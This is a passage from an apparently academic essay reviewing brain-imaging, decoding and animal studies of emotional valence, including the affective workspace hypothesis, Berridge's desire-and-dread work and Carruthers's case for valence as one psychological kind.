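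Lindquist and colleagues placed a 12-millimetre sphere around each peak. They counted every voxel inside a sphere as active in that contrast and every other voxel as inactive, so a paper that listed many peaks close together gained no extra influence there. They weighted each contrast by the square root of its number of participants, and gave less weight to contrasts that used weaker statistical methods. Suppose three equally rigorous contrasts have 9, 16 and 25 participants, so their weights are 3, 4 and 5. If only the first and third have a peak whose sphere includes a voxel, that voxel's score is (3 + 5) ÷ 12, or about 0.67.

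Some voxels will get high scores by luck, so a computer scattered the same clusters of activity around the brain at random 5,000 times. A voxel counted as consistently active only if its real score was higher than random placement would readily produce. The scores measure how often studies report activity near a voxel, not how strong the activity was.

The valence comparisons used 446 of the contrasts. Of these, 110 compared positive states with neutral ones and 255 compared negative states with neutral ones. Another 36 tested for more activity in positive than in negative states, and 45 tested for the reverse.

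### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows how active a region might be under each hypothesis. The numbers are invented.

| Type of region | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bivalent, for pleasure | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bivalent, for displeasure | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Affective workspace | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The bipolar hypothesis is that brain activity rises or falls steadily as feelings go from unpleasant to pleasant. The bivalent hypothesis is that one set of regions responds only to pleasure and another only to displeasure. Psychologists first developed both ideas to explain how people rate their feelings.

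The third hypothesis is that the brain has an affective workspace, a set of regions that take part flexibly in both positive and negative states. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau proposed it in 2009. It resembles what the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman called a neural reference space, which is all the neurons that may help produce a given class of mental events. No neuron has to take part in every such event. The pleasure of meeting a friend at work might involve a somewhat different group of neurons from the pleasure of meeting the same friend in a pub, and some of those neurons might contribute to displeasure on another day.

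Animal research gave Lindquist and colleagues a reason to take the affective workspace hypothesis seriously. In rats that feel safe, disrupting glutamate signalling at the front of the nucleus accumbens shell produces appetitive behaviour. In a threatening place, the same disruption begins to produce aversive behaviour instead. Even in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, one smell-sensitive neuron can direct the worm towards an odour or away from it, depending on the other chemicals present.

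### What the pooled scans showed

One cluster, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring anterior cingulate, fitted the bipolar pattern. No region showed the opposite pattern, with activity rising as feelings became more unpleasant.

No voxels met the test for responding only to positive states or only to negative ones. Many regions were active more often for both than for neutral states, including the amygdala, anterior insula, ventral striatum, thalamus, and parts of the prefrontal and cingulate cortex. Near one point in the right amygdala, 22% of the positive contrasts and 21% of the negative ones showed activity. Nearly four in five contrasts showed none there, so "consistent" activity here means activity more often than chance.

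Within this shared set, the left amygdala and left anterior insula responded more to negative states than to positive ones, and no region responded more to positive ones. This counts against Martinez Bedard's proposal that negative emotion belongs to the right side of the brain. Lindquist and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because bad things attract more attention than good ones, or because the unpleasant stimuli in experiments are more arousing.

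Lindquist and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on the maps from 80 positive and 80 negative contrasts. They then tested it on 20 new contrasts of each type, and repeated this process 100 times with different selections. Its average accuracy was 52%, no better than chance. Researchers have since built a classifier for pooled data that can distinguish pleasant from unpleasant states, though not in highly social situations. The first classifier's failure therefore does not show that pooled data contain no information about valence.

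### What the method could miss

The test of the bipolar hypothesis was incomplete because the database contained no decreases below neutral activity, which few studies report. Lindquist and colleagues instead looked for regions that appeared more often in comparisons of positive with negative states than in comparisons of positive with neutral states. The bipolar region in the table passes this test because its activity differs by 2 in the first comparison and by 1 in the second. But a region with levels of 2 for positive, 2 for neutral and 1 for negative states would also pass, even though it responds only to displeasure, by becoming less active. The ventromedial cluster might be either type.

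The evidence about positive states is also thinner. Negative states were contrasted with neutral ones more than twice as often as positive states were, and the search for voxels exclusive to pleasure relied heavily on the 36 contrasts testing for more activity in positive than in negative states. If one in five of those reported a region, that would be only about seven contrasts, so a small pleasure region could easily have been missed. The classifier did not have this problem, because it received equal numbers of each type.

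Lindquist and colleagues excluded studies of reward and loss because wanting a reward differs from enjoying it. This keeps the results closer to felt valence, but it removes many experiments in which people won or lost something they cared about. The exclusion probably did not create the main result, since a 2011 meta-analysis of 142 reward studies by Liu and colleagues found that a largely similar set of regions, plus the posterior cingulate cortex, was active for both gains and losses.

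Pooling peaks also discards fine detail. Neurons for pleasure and displeasure could lie side by side in the amygdala, and a sphere around a peak would include both, so a tally of peaks would reveal little about which were active. *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions* (Bo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares how well the amygdala's average activity and the pattern of activity across its voxels predict valence. A list of peaks doesn't contain enough information to make this comparison.

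The shared regions might represent arousal rather than valence. Pleasant and unpleasant stimuli are usually both more arousing than neutral ones, and activity in the amygdala and anterior insula increases with self-reported arousal. *On joy and sorrow*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies of music, uses the comparison between emotional and neutral music to test for arousal, whereas Lindquist and colleagues treat much the same comparison as evidence of an affective workspace. They acknowledge the problem and suggest that some of these regions may represent arousal while others, perhaps including the ventromedial cortex, represent valence. If so, the long list of shared regions overstates the evidence for a flexible valence system, and the single bipolar cluster matters more.

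The database also combines studies of feeling an emotion with studies of perceiving one. A person who sees a photograph of a smiling stranger counts as being in a positive state, but may feel very little. *The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012), an earlier meta-analysis of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, reports that the amygdala was more consistently active than other brain regions when people perceived fear, but not when they experienced it. The left amygdala was also unlikely to become more active when people produced an emotion by remembering or imagining something. Some of the activity in the workspace may therefore reflect noticing an important sight, whether or not it makes the viewer feel good or bad.

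### Panksepp's objection to fMRI

Panksepp argued in 2007 that fMRI is poorly suited to studying feelings. Experimenters use it to measure responses to precisely timed events, often only seconds apart, which favours perception and thought over strong feelings that build up slowly. Participants also have to keep still, so they cannot sob, wrestle or shake with laughter. And the subcortical circuits he studied are hard to tell apart in a scan because they fire slowly, overlap within small spaces and rely heavily on chemicals that spread through the brain.

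Panksepp preferred PET, which can measure activity over minutes and lets people enter a strong emotional state before the scan begins. He cited a 2000 PET study by Antonio Damasio and colleagues, in which strong sadness, fear, anger and joy affected distinct brain regions that researchers had long linked to emotion in animals. Blood flow fell in many parts of the outer cortex. Panksepp suggested that meta-analyses of feelings should perhaps use only PET studies.

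The 2016 meta-analysis combined PET with fMRI, so it does not answer his objection. The objection is a good reason not to treat the absence of a pleasure region in these scans as evidence that PLAY and SEEKING lack separate circuits. But it does not undermine the finding of shared activity in the amygdala and insula, and it is not evidence that the feelings of play and anticipation differ in valence. Researchers could test part of the objection by analysing the PET studies separately, though there may be too few on positive states to reveal much.

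### Eight predictions about relived emotions

Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues (2022), in *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory*, used fMRI in a way that meets some of Panksepp's concerns. They asked 37 people to choose two intensely angry, two sad and two happy events from their own lives, along with two neutral ones. In the scanner, each person saw a word that stood for one of the events, closed their eyes and tried to relive it for 61 seconds. They then rated how intense the emotion had been.

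The researchers tested six predictions from basic emotion theory, which holds that each basic emotion has its own inherited circuit, and two from psychological construction. In the table, "pattern" means how activity varies from voxel to voxel.

| Prediction | Theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each emotion activates its own regions | Basic emotion | No |
| Two events with the same emotion activate similar regions | Basic emotion | Happiness only |
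| Such events have more similar patterns than events with different emotions, relative to neutral memories | Basic emotion | No |
| An emotion activates the same regions in different people | Basic emotion | No region in more than 19% of people |
| Different people's patterns are more alike for the same emotion than for different ones | Basic emotion | Yes for happiness and overall; partly for anger; not for sadness |
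| Different emotions activate overlapping regions | Construction | Yes |
| People with stronger activity in a region during one emotion also have it during others | Construction | Yes |
| Events with the same emotion have more similar patterns, relative to a resting baseline | Basic emotion | Anger only |

Gündem and colleagues conclude that the results favour psychological construction. This is fair when the alternative is a theory that assigns each emotion to one region, but the constructionist predictions were easier to satisfy. In every emotional condition, participants remembered an event with their eyes closed, and the researchers acknowledge that this would produce some overlap whatever the participants felt.

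The study is a weaker test of Panksepp's theory. Participants lay motionless, and remembering a birth or a quarrel takes a good deal of thought, although a minute is long enough for a feeling to develop and most participants said afterwards that they had relived their emotions intensely. The researchers chose cortical regions for their specific tests, such as the orbitofrontal cortex for anger, whereas Panksepp thought the most important sites were much lower in the brain. The two happy events did activate some of the same parts of the midbrain, which contains the PAG, but this does not show that the PAG itself was active. Both also activated early visual areas, which the researchers think may reflect vivid mental images.

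The study also provides little evidence about valence, because happiness was its only positive emotion. If different people's brain patterns are more alike when they are happy, the similarity might be specific to happiness or common to all pleasant states. Testing a second positive emotion, such as playful excitement or calm, could help distinguish these possibilities.

### Earlier and later meta-analyses

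Earlier meta-analyses disagreed more about individual emotions than about valence. In 2003, Murphy and colleagues found no clear spatial separation between positive and negative emotions. Vytal and Hamann (2010), in *Neuroimaging Support for Discrete Neural Correlates of Basic Emotions*, argued that imaging supports distinct brain correlates for emotions such as happiness and fear. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as distinct. A region can be more active in fear than in anger without being active only in fear. In 2012, Lindquist, Wager and colleagues found several such differences but no region specific to one emotion.

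The clearest exception for valence is a 2004 review by Kringelbach and Rolls, which found that monetary gains tended to activate the middle of the orbitofrontal cortex, while losses tended to activate its outer parts. Lindquist and colleagues did not find this division, possibly because they excluded reward studies.

Newer work adds detail but does not retest the three hypotheses. Mansueto, Angrilli and Spironelli (2025), in *Emotional pictures in the brain and their interaction with the task*, pooled 97 papers from 2000 to 2023 and accounted for how demanding people's tasks were while they viewed the pictures. Unpleasant pictures activated several areas on the right side of the brain during demanding tasks, but during easier tasks or passive viewing, most of the main areas were on the left or on both sides. This dependence on the task fits the idea of a flexible workspace. However, Mansueto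 and colleagues had too few studies of pleasant pictures during demanding tasks to analyse them. *On joy and sorrow* does compare pleasant and unpleasant music directly, but with only 22 contrasts in one direction and 17 in the other, so evidence about pleasure remains scarce.

### A kind without a fixed location

The meta-analysis counts against one version of mechanistic unity, in which all pleasures depend on activity in a dedicated pleasure region. It also does not support the claim that positive and negative affect are two kinds with separate locations in the brain.

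However, a mechanism need not have a fixed location. A computer may load the same program into a different part of its memory each time the program runs. Averaging the activity of each memory cell across hundreds of computers running that program would reveal no consistent location for it. Pleasantness could similarly depend on one form of neural organisation that occurs in different groups of neurons.

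The workspace hypothesis is also compatible with pleasure having several mechanisms. Biologists use "degeneracy" for cases in which different structures perform the same function. If the neurons that make dinner pleasant work quite differently from those that make play pleasant, the two states might share a function but not a mechanism. Researchers cannot use the pooled scans to distinguish this possibility from a single mobile mechanism, because both would produce overlapping activity and no dedicated region.

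Constructionists cannot use this flexibility to defend valence alone. In 2006, Barrett treated the fact that only about half of fear studies showed amygdala activity as evidence against fear being a natural kind. In the 2016 results for valence, the highest proportion listed for any shared region is 26%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the later ones count weighted contrasts, but valence clearly has no more reliable a location than fear had. If valence can be real without a reliable location, so can fear. Lindquist, Wager and colleagues accept that a theory of emotions as natural kinds need not assign each emotion a location in the brain, and give Ekman's affect programmes as an example.

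To find out whether the changing groups of neurons have anything in common, researchers have to compare patterns of activity within individual brains and see whether a pattern that distinguishes good from bad tastes also distinguishes good from bad sights.

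## Whether brain patterns and neurons carry a shared valence code

A brain region's pattern of activity can differ between a pleasant experience and an unpleasant one even when its average activity is the same. Suppose the region has two voxels. A pleasant taste produces activity of 3 in the first and 1 in the second, while an unpleasant taste produces 1 and 3. The average is 2 both times, but the first voxel's activity minus the second's is 2 for the pleasant taste and −2 for the unpleasant one.

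Pattern decoding applies this idea to hundreds of voxels at once. Researchers scan people while they sample many tastes and ask them to rate each one. A program called a decoder gives every voxel a weight, so that the weighted sum of activity matches the ratings as closely as possible. The researchers then test how well the same weights predict ratings of tastes the decoder was not trained on.

If the predictions are accurate, the region contains information about how pleasant tastes are. To test whether other pleasures share the code, researchers can apply the taste decoder to pictures without retraining it, which is called cross-decoding. If pleasant pictures also produce 3 and 1, the decoder will classify them as pleasant. If different voxels encode the pleasantness of pictures, the taste decoder will do no better than chance, even if a decoder trained on pictures works well.

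### Pictures, tastes and sounds

Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals*, made this comparison with 16 people. Each person saw 128 photographs in the scanner and rated how positive and how negative each one was, on separate scales. They then received sweet, sour, salty, bitter and tasteless liquids through tubes, 100 times in all, and rated these the same way.

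The researchers calculated how similar the patterns of activity were in each pair of trials. In a region that represents valence, trials with similar ratings should produce similar patterns, and the best and worst trials should produce the least similar ones. The orbitofrontal cortex showed this relationship for pairs of pictures, pairs of tastes, and pairs of one picture and one taste.

In the ventral temporal cortex, which helps people recognise objects, patterns also followed valence for pictures and for tastes, but the two sets of patterns did not match. If the researchers had tested each sense separately, they would have found valence in both regions and might have concluded that both had a shared code.

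In the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex, average activity rose as pictures became more positive and as they became more negative, which on its own would suggest a response to arousal. But the patterns of activity in the same voxels placed positive and negative pictures at opposite ends of a scale. So some of the regions that responded to both pleasure and displeasure in the pooled scans may still represent valence.

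Chikazoe and colleagues could even use some people's responses to pictures to classify how other people responded to tastes. They were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, so the shared valence code is detectable but faint. By comparison, they could identify from the ventral temporal cortex which picture someone was looking at with 80% accuracy.

The ratings themselves fit a single scale fairly well. People's positive and negative ratings of the pictures correlated at −0.53 on average, close to the −0.56 that an error-free bipolar scale produced in the example of a person's mood over five days.

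Whether the match between senses involves pleasure is less clear. Sweet was probably the only one of the four tastes that most people enjoyed, so much of the match could come from unpleasant tastes and pictures. *Representations of modality specific affective processing* also reports a conflicting result from an experiment in which people saw pictures and heard sounds but did not have to evaluate them. Their brain activity differed between good and bad pictures and between good and bad sounds, but the researchers found no significant sensitivity to valence across the two senses.

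### Four kinds of displeasure

Researchers have tested displeasure more thoroughly. In an experiment with 55 people, they applied painful heat and pressure, played unpleasant sounds and showed unpleasant pictures, each at four levels of intensity. They then looked simultaneously for one brain pattern that predicted people's ratings of all four kinds of stimulus and four patterns that each predicted ratings of only one kind.

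The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each pattern explained. The third column of figures shows variation that either pattern could explain, so the analysis cannot assign it to one of them.

| Stimulus | Common pattern only | Specific pattern only | Either pattern | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful pressure | 33% | 34% | 10% | 23% |
| Painful heat | 31% | 23% | 32% | 14% |
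| Unpleasant sounds | 34% | 29% | 5% | 32% |
| Unpleasant pictures | 21% | 32% | 25% | 22% |

These figures are high partly because the researchers averaged each person's ratings at each intensity level, which removes much of the noise in single trials. The common pattern predicted how people rated unpleasant stimuli but did not respond in the same way to pleasant pictures, so it did not just track arousal.

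The researchers concluded that unpleasant experience can't be completely reduced to one dimension such as valence. That would follow if the patterns specific to each kind of stimulus were part of the unpleasantness. But most of the regions that were selective for one kind of stimulus were sensory, such as the visual cortex for pictures. Activity in these regions might track how loud a noise is or how gruesome a picture is, and so predict how bad people find it, without being part of the unpleasantness.

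The common pattern can also be interpreted as a pattern for wanting to avoid things. Strictly, this is what the experiment found, because the scale asked people how much they wanted to avoid the experience in future, not how unpleasant it felt. The two probably go together for burns and horrible noises, but they can differ, as when someone on a diet wants to avoid a dessert they love.

### Chilli and chocolate

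In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured feelings more directly and included a real pleasure. They delivered chocolate or capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, into the mouths of 58 people in a scanner. During each 14.5-minute scan, participants continuously rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt.

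Seven of 48 brain regions contained patterns that predicted ratings of both pain and pleasure. These seven regions, which included the amygdala, part of the insula and part of the orbitofrontal cortex, largely match the affective workspace. Lee and colleagues then trained two decoders on them, one to predict valence (the signed rating) and one to predict intensity (its absolute value, so that −6 and 6 both counted as 6).

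The valence decoder's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.11 with people's ratings, compared with 0.25 for the intensity decoder. Squaring these correlations gives a rough estimate of the variation each decoder explained, about 1% for valence and 6% for intensity. Both decoders also predicted better than chance in a separate group of 62 people. They relied on largely different voxels, so the valence decoder was not just picking up intensity.

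The workspace regions therefore seem to contain information about valence as well as intensity, but it is easier to extract the intensity.

However, Lee and colleagues trained the valence decoder on chilli and chocolate together. A decoder trained this way can succeed without a shared code by giving negative weights to voxels that respond only to chilli and positive weights to voxels that respond only to chocolate. The weighted sum would then run from bad to good even though nothing in the brain encoded that scale.

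The experiment also reveals little about Panksepp's subcortical sites. Predictions from brainstem activity were poor, but Lee and colleagues point out that the signal is weak in scans of that area.

### From bad smells to good ones

To rule out separate codes for pleasantness and unpleasantness, researchers can train a decoder on one half of the pleasantness scale and test it on the other. Sagar, Zelano and Kahnt (2026) did this in *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*, with three people who each spent 18 hours in a scanner smelling 160 odours. They rated each one from −10 to 10.

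A decoder could be trained only on unpleasant odours, rated from −8 to −2, to learn which changes in a brain region's activity go with an odour being less bad. If the region uses one scale for valence, the same changes should continue across pleasant odours, rated from 2 to 8, and the decoder should rank them correctly. If good and bad odours have separate codes, it should do no better than chance. If the region instead represents salience, meaning how strongly good or bad an odour is, the pattern for 8 would resemble the pattern for −8, and the decoder would rank the best odours as the worst.

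Cross-decoding did no better than chance in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell, or in the amygdala. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the predictions were significantly worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.07 between predicted and actual pleasantness. No region showed the positive correlation that a single valence scale would produce.

Sagar and colleagues had first trained ordinary decoders on the whole range of odours, and these decoders predicted valence in every region examined. They could have relied on separate codes for good and bad odours, or on a simple difference between the two groups. This is a reason for caution about other experiments that report a continuous valence code after training or comparing across the whole scale.

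A correlation of −0.07 in three people is weak evidence for a salience code, and chance performance in the amygdala could mean that the decoder missed a weak shared code. Even if pleasant and unpleasant odours have separate codes, pleasant smells might still share a code with pleasant tastes and pleasant company. To find out, researchers would have to train a decoder on degrees of one pleasure and test it on degrees of another, which was not done in any of these experiments.

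### Films and the amygdala

Outside the laboratory, feelings change with a story or a conversation. *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching* (Ke, Song and colleagues, 2025) used scans of people watching an episode of either *Sherlock* or *Friday Night Lights*. Another 120 people watched one of the episodes outside the scanner and continuously rated either their valence or their arousal. The study's decoders used connectivity, or how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together.

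A decoder trained on arousal in one episode predicted arousal in the other (correlations of 0.27 and 0.20 in the two directions) and in two further films. Ke and colleagues found no evidence of a valence pattern that generalised. The raters agreed well about valence, so inconsistent ratings do not explain the failure to find one. But the researchers calculated connectivity over periods of about 45 seconds, during which a scene can go from funny to horrifying. The people in the scanner may also have felt differently from the raters.

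Local patterns of activity may be more informative than connectivity. *Identifying Core Affect in Individuals from fMRI Responses* reports that such patterns revealed the valence of audiovisual clips for most participants, even with a decoder trained on other people's scans. But all the clips combined sight and sound, so this result does not show that different senses share a code.

Studies of rodents have found separate groups of neurons in the amygdala that respond more strongly to good or to bad things. Bo and colleagues looked for a similar mixture in 20 people who viewed pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures, with the pleasant and unpleasant ones about equally arousing. If some voxels respond more strongly to pleasant pictures and others to unpleasant ones, the pattern of activity across voxels should predict valence better than the average activity does.

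In the core of the amygdala, the pattern of responses across voxels predicted the pictures' standard valence ratings about as well as the average response did (correlations of 0.164 and 0.157), and 98.8% of the voxels responded more to unpleasant pictures than to pleasant ones. Most of the voxels that responded more to pleasant pictures were in the surrounding area, and when Bo and colleagues included that area, the pattern predicted valence better than the average did.

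The human amygdala may therefore work differently from a rodent's, or the difference may come from the measurements, because a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If 60% of them responded more to bad things and 40% more to good ones, the voxel would probably seem to respond more to bad things. To find out whether some neurons are dedicated to valence, researchers need to study individual cells, and they mostly do this in other animals.

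### Modules and modes

Berridge, who distinguished liking from wanting, describes two ways in which neurons could produce valence. A module is a group of neurons dedicated to one valence, so it always produces desire, for example. A mode is one of several states that the same neurons can be in, and the valence they produce depends on their state.

The nucleus accumbens at first seems to contain many modules. *Desire and Dread from the Nucleus Accumbens* compares its medial shell to a keyboard. Researchers inject the shell with tiny amounts of a drug that either blocks glutamate signals or activates receptors for GABA, a chemical that inhibits neurons. At the front of the shell, either drug makes rats eat and drink intensely. Farther back, the injections increasingly produce fear, and the rats give distress calls, try to escape and kick up their bedding, as wild rodents kick sand at snakes.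 Injections near the middle produce both desire and fear.

According to the University of Michigan's *Changing stress levels can make brain flip from “desire” to “dread”*, Berridge's group then gave the injections either in the rats' familiar home or in a laboratory with bright lights and loud music. The drug produced only desire at nearly every site when the rats were at home, but intense fear at most of those sites in the stressful laboratory. Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015) discuss how the same site in the same rat can be retuned to produce opposite behaviour in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*.

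This is good evidence for modes, but they are probably modes of motivation, so a site that switches from wanting to fear may not also switch from pleasure to displeasure. Blocking glutamate in the accumbens changed how much rats ate and how fearfully they behaved, but not how much they seemed to like sugar. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, accordingly treats wanting and fear as processes that share mechanisms in the accumbens.

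An older experiment shows that motivation can increase greatly without an increase in pleasure. Berridge and Valenstein electrically stimulated rats' lateral hypothalamus, which made them eat more than four times as much. The rats showed no more signs of liking sugar than before and, if anything, more disgust.

Liking may depend on more specialised neurons. According to Castro and colleagues, the hot spot in the ventral pallidum is the only known site where damage turns a rat's liking for sugar into disgust. But researchers would have to vary the rats' surroundings, as they did when studying the accumbens, before concluding that this site is a module.

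A mode can involve a single type of cell. The nematode's switching neuron belongs to a pair called AWC. Khan, Hartmann and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent reversal of odorant preference is driven by inversion of the response*, found how the switch happens for certain alcohols that bacteria produce. Alone, these alcohols inhibit AWC, and the worm approaches. When certain other attractive chemicals are already present, the same alcohols excite AWC, and the worm moves away.

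In the worm, the activity of the AWC neurons correlates with the direction of movement, not with the identity of the chemical. In the rat's accumbens, the same drug injected at the same site leads to opposite behaviour depending on the state of the rest of the brain. Both are examples of flexible valence, but an observer could predict the worm's behaviour from recordings of the AWC neurons alone, whereas the injection site alone would not be enough to predict the rat's.

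Nematodes can also switch between approach and avoidance further along the neural pathway. *A Single Set of Interneurons Drives Opposite Behaviors in C. elegans* (2017) reports that worms approach or avoid carbon dioxide depending on how much of it they have recently encountered, and that both reactions depend on the same neurons between the senses and the muscles. These results concern valence in the sense of approach and avoidance, so accepting them doesn't require assuming that worms enjoy anything.

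### Four ways to wire good and bad

In *Neural Circuit Motifs in Valence Processing* (2018), the neuroscientist Kay Tye identifies four arrangements of neurons, or motifs, that recur in research on valence. Tye uses "valence" to mean whether an internal state is positive, supporting approach, or negative, supporting avoidance. She says that behaviour is only a proxy for how an animal feels.

| Motif | How it works | Example | Limitation |
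|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled lines | Good and bad stimuli have separate pathways from sensation to action | Sweet and bitter tastes reach different parts of the amygdala | Cannot easily explain why salt tastes good only when an animal needs it |
| Divergent paths | One region receives a signal and sends it along one of several routes, depending on learning | Neurons in the basolateral amygdala promote reward through the accumbens and avoidance through the central amygdala | Neurons on the same route can respond differently |
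| Opposing components | Two types of neuron send opposite signals to the same target | In the pathway from the lateral hypothalamus to the ventral tegmental area, GABA neurons promote reward and glutamate neurons promote aversion | Does not explain how animals learn from a single event |
| Neuromodulatory gain | Slower chemicals strengthen or weaken signals in the other motifs | Dopamine supports reward in the ventral striatum and aversion in the prefrontal cortex | Very hard to test |

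Labelled lines are fast and reliable, which is useful when a taste may indicate poison. But an animal with only labelled lines could not weigh the smell of food against the smell of a cat, because the signals have to converge for that, as they do when opposing components reach the same target.

The motifs are a serious problem for mechanistic unity if unity means one mechanism from start to finish. A fixed pathway can make sweetness attractive, while a tone that predicts food becomes attractive because learning has changed connections in the amygdala. The two processes could still converge on a shared final stage, a possibility that Panksepp's drug experiments also left open.

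### What counts as a valence neuron

A neuron that responds to sugar but not to bitter quinine may only encode sweetness. In *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence*, Mohanta and Tye (2025) therefore set two conditions for a neuron that encodes valence. It must respond differently to good and bad stimuli, and this difference must be separable from other features of the stimuli, such as which sense they engage. Chocolate milk and the odour of a female are both good to a male mouse but have little else in common. A valence neuron should respond to both in the same way, and in a different way to quinine and the odour of a predator.

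Rats' facial reactions to tastes come close to meeting these conditions. Castro and colleagues note that sugar and weak salt solutions taste different but produce the same signs of liking. A very salty solution normally disgusts rats, but they show signs of liking it when their bodies lack salt. The reaction therefore depends on how good the taste is for the rat at that moment. But this is evidence only about taste, since rats do not show the same reactions to a playmate.

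Mohanta and Tye review a study by Biane and colleagues, who recorded neurons in the ventral hippocampus during six experiments. The team compared stimuli from different senses, taught animals that neutral cues predicted good or bad outcomes, and paired a taste the animals liked with illness to make it unpleasant. The neurons carried information about particular stimuli, but the team found no general code for good and bad.

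Researchers have made animals approach or avoid things by using light to control neurons in the cortical amygdala, which receives signals about smells. Yet the neurons there represent each odour separately and do not reduce it to good or bad. A circuit can therefore make an animal approach or avoid something without containing a valence code. This means that the animals' behaviour during stimulation in Panksepp's experiments does not show where in the brain valence is represented.

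Mohanta and Tye expect most of the brain's processing of good and bad to follow direct pathways from stimulus to response. They think more abstract valence codes exist in a few areas, including the basolateral amygdala and the nucleus accumbens. Direct pathways are faster, but an abstract code helps an animal generalise. For example, a person who has survived an encounter with a lion is also wary of a tiger.

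*Amygdalostriatal transition zone neurons encode sustained cue responses to guide defensive behaviors* reports neurons that responded strongly to a cue for an electric shock. Silencing them reduced defensive behaviour but left responses to reward intact. The researchers hesitated to call this response negative valence because they had used only one cue and one outcome of each type, and because the neurons did not seem to respond to places where the animals had received shocks.

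### Salience, choice and ratings

A code that different senses share may represent something other than how good a stimulus feels, such as its salience. Salience is the most likely explanation of the orbitofrontal result for odours. It does not explain the patterns that Chikazoe and colleagues found, because a salience code would have produced similar patterns for the best and worst pictures.

The value people assign to options when choosing is a stronger alternative explanation for a shared signal. In *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024) had people choose between musical tones, between coloured patterns, or between a tone and a pattern, to win money. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of the options whichever sense they involved. People had no reason to enjoy a high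 tone more than a low one, except that it might earn them money. A shared signal in this region can therefore reflect what an option is worth rather than how pleasant it feels, as Dolega's distinction between value and felt valence would suggest.

Other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex had separate signals for the value of sounds and sights. These signals disappeared when people followed instructions about which option to pick. So whether a region shows a code for value can depend on the task people do in the scanner, and the same may be true of codes for valence.

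Evidence for a shared valence code may partly reflect the act of rating. To rate a photograph and a sip of quinine on the same scale, a person has to convert both into a position on that scale, and a decoder might detect the result of that conversion. The studies that found a pattern common to four kinds of displeasure and a match between pictures and tastes both had people rate every stimulus in the scanner. Two studies found no shared valence code: the experiment on pictures and sounds, which did not require people to evaluate anything, and the *Sherlock* study, whose viewers rated nothing while being scanned. These experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a suspicion. Researchers could test it by training a decoder on tastes and applying it to people laughing with a friend, with no ratings or choices in either case.

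On all three explanations, the brain would still put different experiences on a common scale, so the decoding results support functional unity better than they support the other claims. If valence is what lets a parent weigh dinner against play, we would expect a shared signal in the prefrontal cortex, whether or not we call it pleasure. Mechanistic unity is plausible only for a late stage of processing, after signals from several kinds of circuit have converged, and nobody has shown that this stage makes anything pleasant.

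Descriptive unity may not require a single scale in the brain. Sagar's three participants rated 160 odours on one scale, although no region of their brains clearly used one. Decoding offers almost no evidence about phenomenal unity, because two pleasures could feel different despite matching brain patterns, or feel the same despite different ones.

A valenced reaction may not require a feeling. Berridge describes an experiment, like those Russell cites on unseen stimuli, in which thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it, while those who saw angry faces drank less and were willing to pay less. Their mood ratings did not change. A decoder that could tell the two groups apart would be detecting a difference between positive and negative that the people did not report feeling.

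## The philosophical case for valence as a single psychological kind

Carruthers would probably say that the thirsty people had pleasure without feeling it, because he thinks valence can be unconscious. In *Valence and Value*, he suggests that scientists know enough about the causes and effects of valence to treat it as one psychological kind. In *Beyond good and bad*, Barlassina (2020) finds three reasons for this in Carruthers's paper: the same brain network is active in many different affective states, one drug, paracetamol, changes the valence of several of them, and people use valence to compare options that have little else in common. Barlassina accepts the conclusion but grants that these reasons may not prove it.

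### One network or two

The network includes the anterior insula, the striatum, and the dorsomedial and ventromedial cortex. It is active for food and money, for sight and touch, and for pleasures that people only imagine.

Much of it belongs to the affective workspace, so, as with the pooled scans, the shared activity might reflect arousal. Also, one of the reviews behind the claim, by Bartra, McGuire and Kable, concerns subjective value, which Dolega distinguishes from felt valence.

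Carruthers gives a different account of the brain in his later *On Valence*, where he links positive valence to the ventral striatum and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, and negative valence mostly to the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. He admits that this is a huge simplification, but he calls the two networks "largely distinct" and concludes that positive and negative valence are two types of representation that people can compare directly.

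This is hard to reconcile with an argument from a single network, or with the 2016 meta-analysis, in which the amygdala, anterior insula and ventral striatum were active in both pleasant and unpleasant states. If the later account is right, positive valence might still be one kind, but the case for treating the whole valence dimension as one kind would have to rest on what positive and negative valence do.

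Carruthers also argues that affective states as a whole form one of Boyd's property clusters. Most of them start with an appraisal, which produces bodily arousal, an urge to act, and valence. This could explain why valence usually comes with arousal and an urge, but the valence in fear could still differ from the valence in grief.

### Paracetamol

DeWall and colleagues gave people paracetamol or a placebo daily for three weeks and asked about their hurt feelings. According to *Social pain*, a systematic review, hurt feelings declined slightly in the paracetamol group and did not change in the placebo group. The difference became significant on the ninth day. In a second experiment, social rejection produced a weaker response in the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate of people on the drug. Researchers associate both regions with the unpleasantness of physical pain.

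Durso, Luttrell and Way extended the finding to pleasure in 2015. People who had taken paracetamol rated unpleasant photographs as less unpleasant, and pleasant ones as less pleasant, than people who had taken a placebo. They also rated both kinds as less arousing. The drug did not affect their ratings of colour saturation, so it had not simply made them avoid the ends of every scale.

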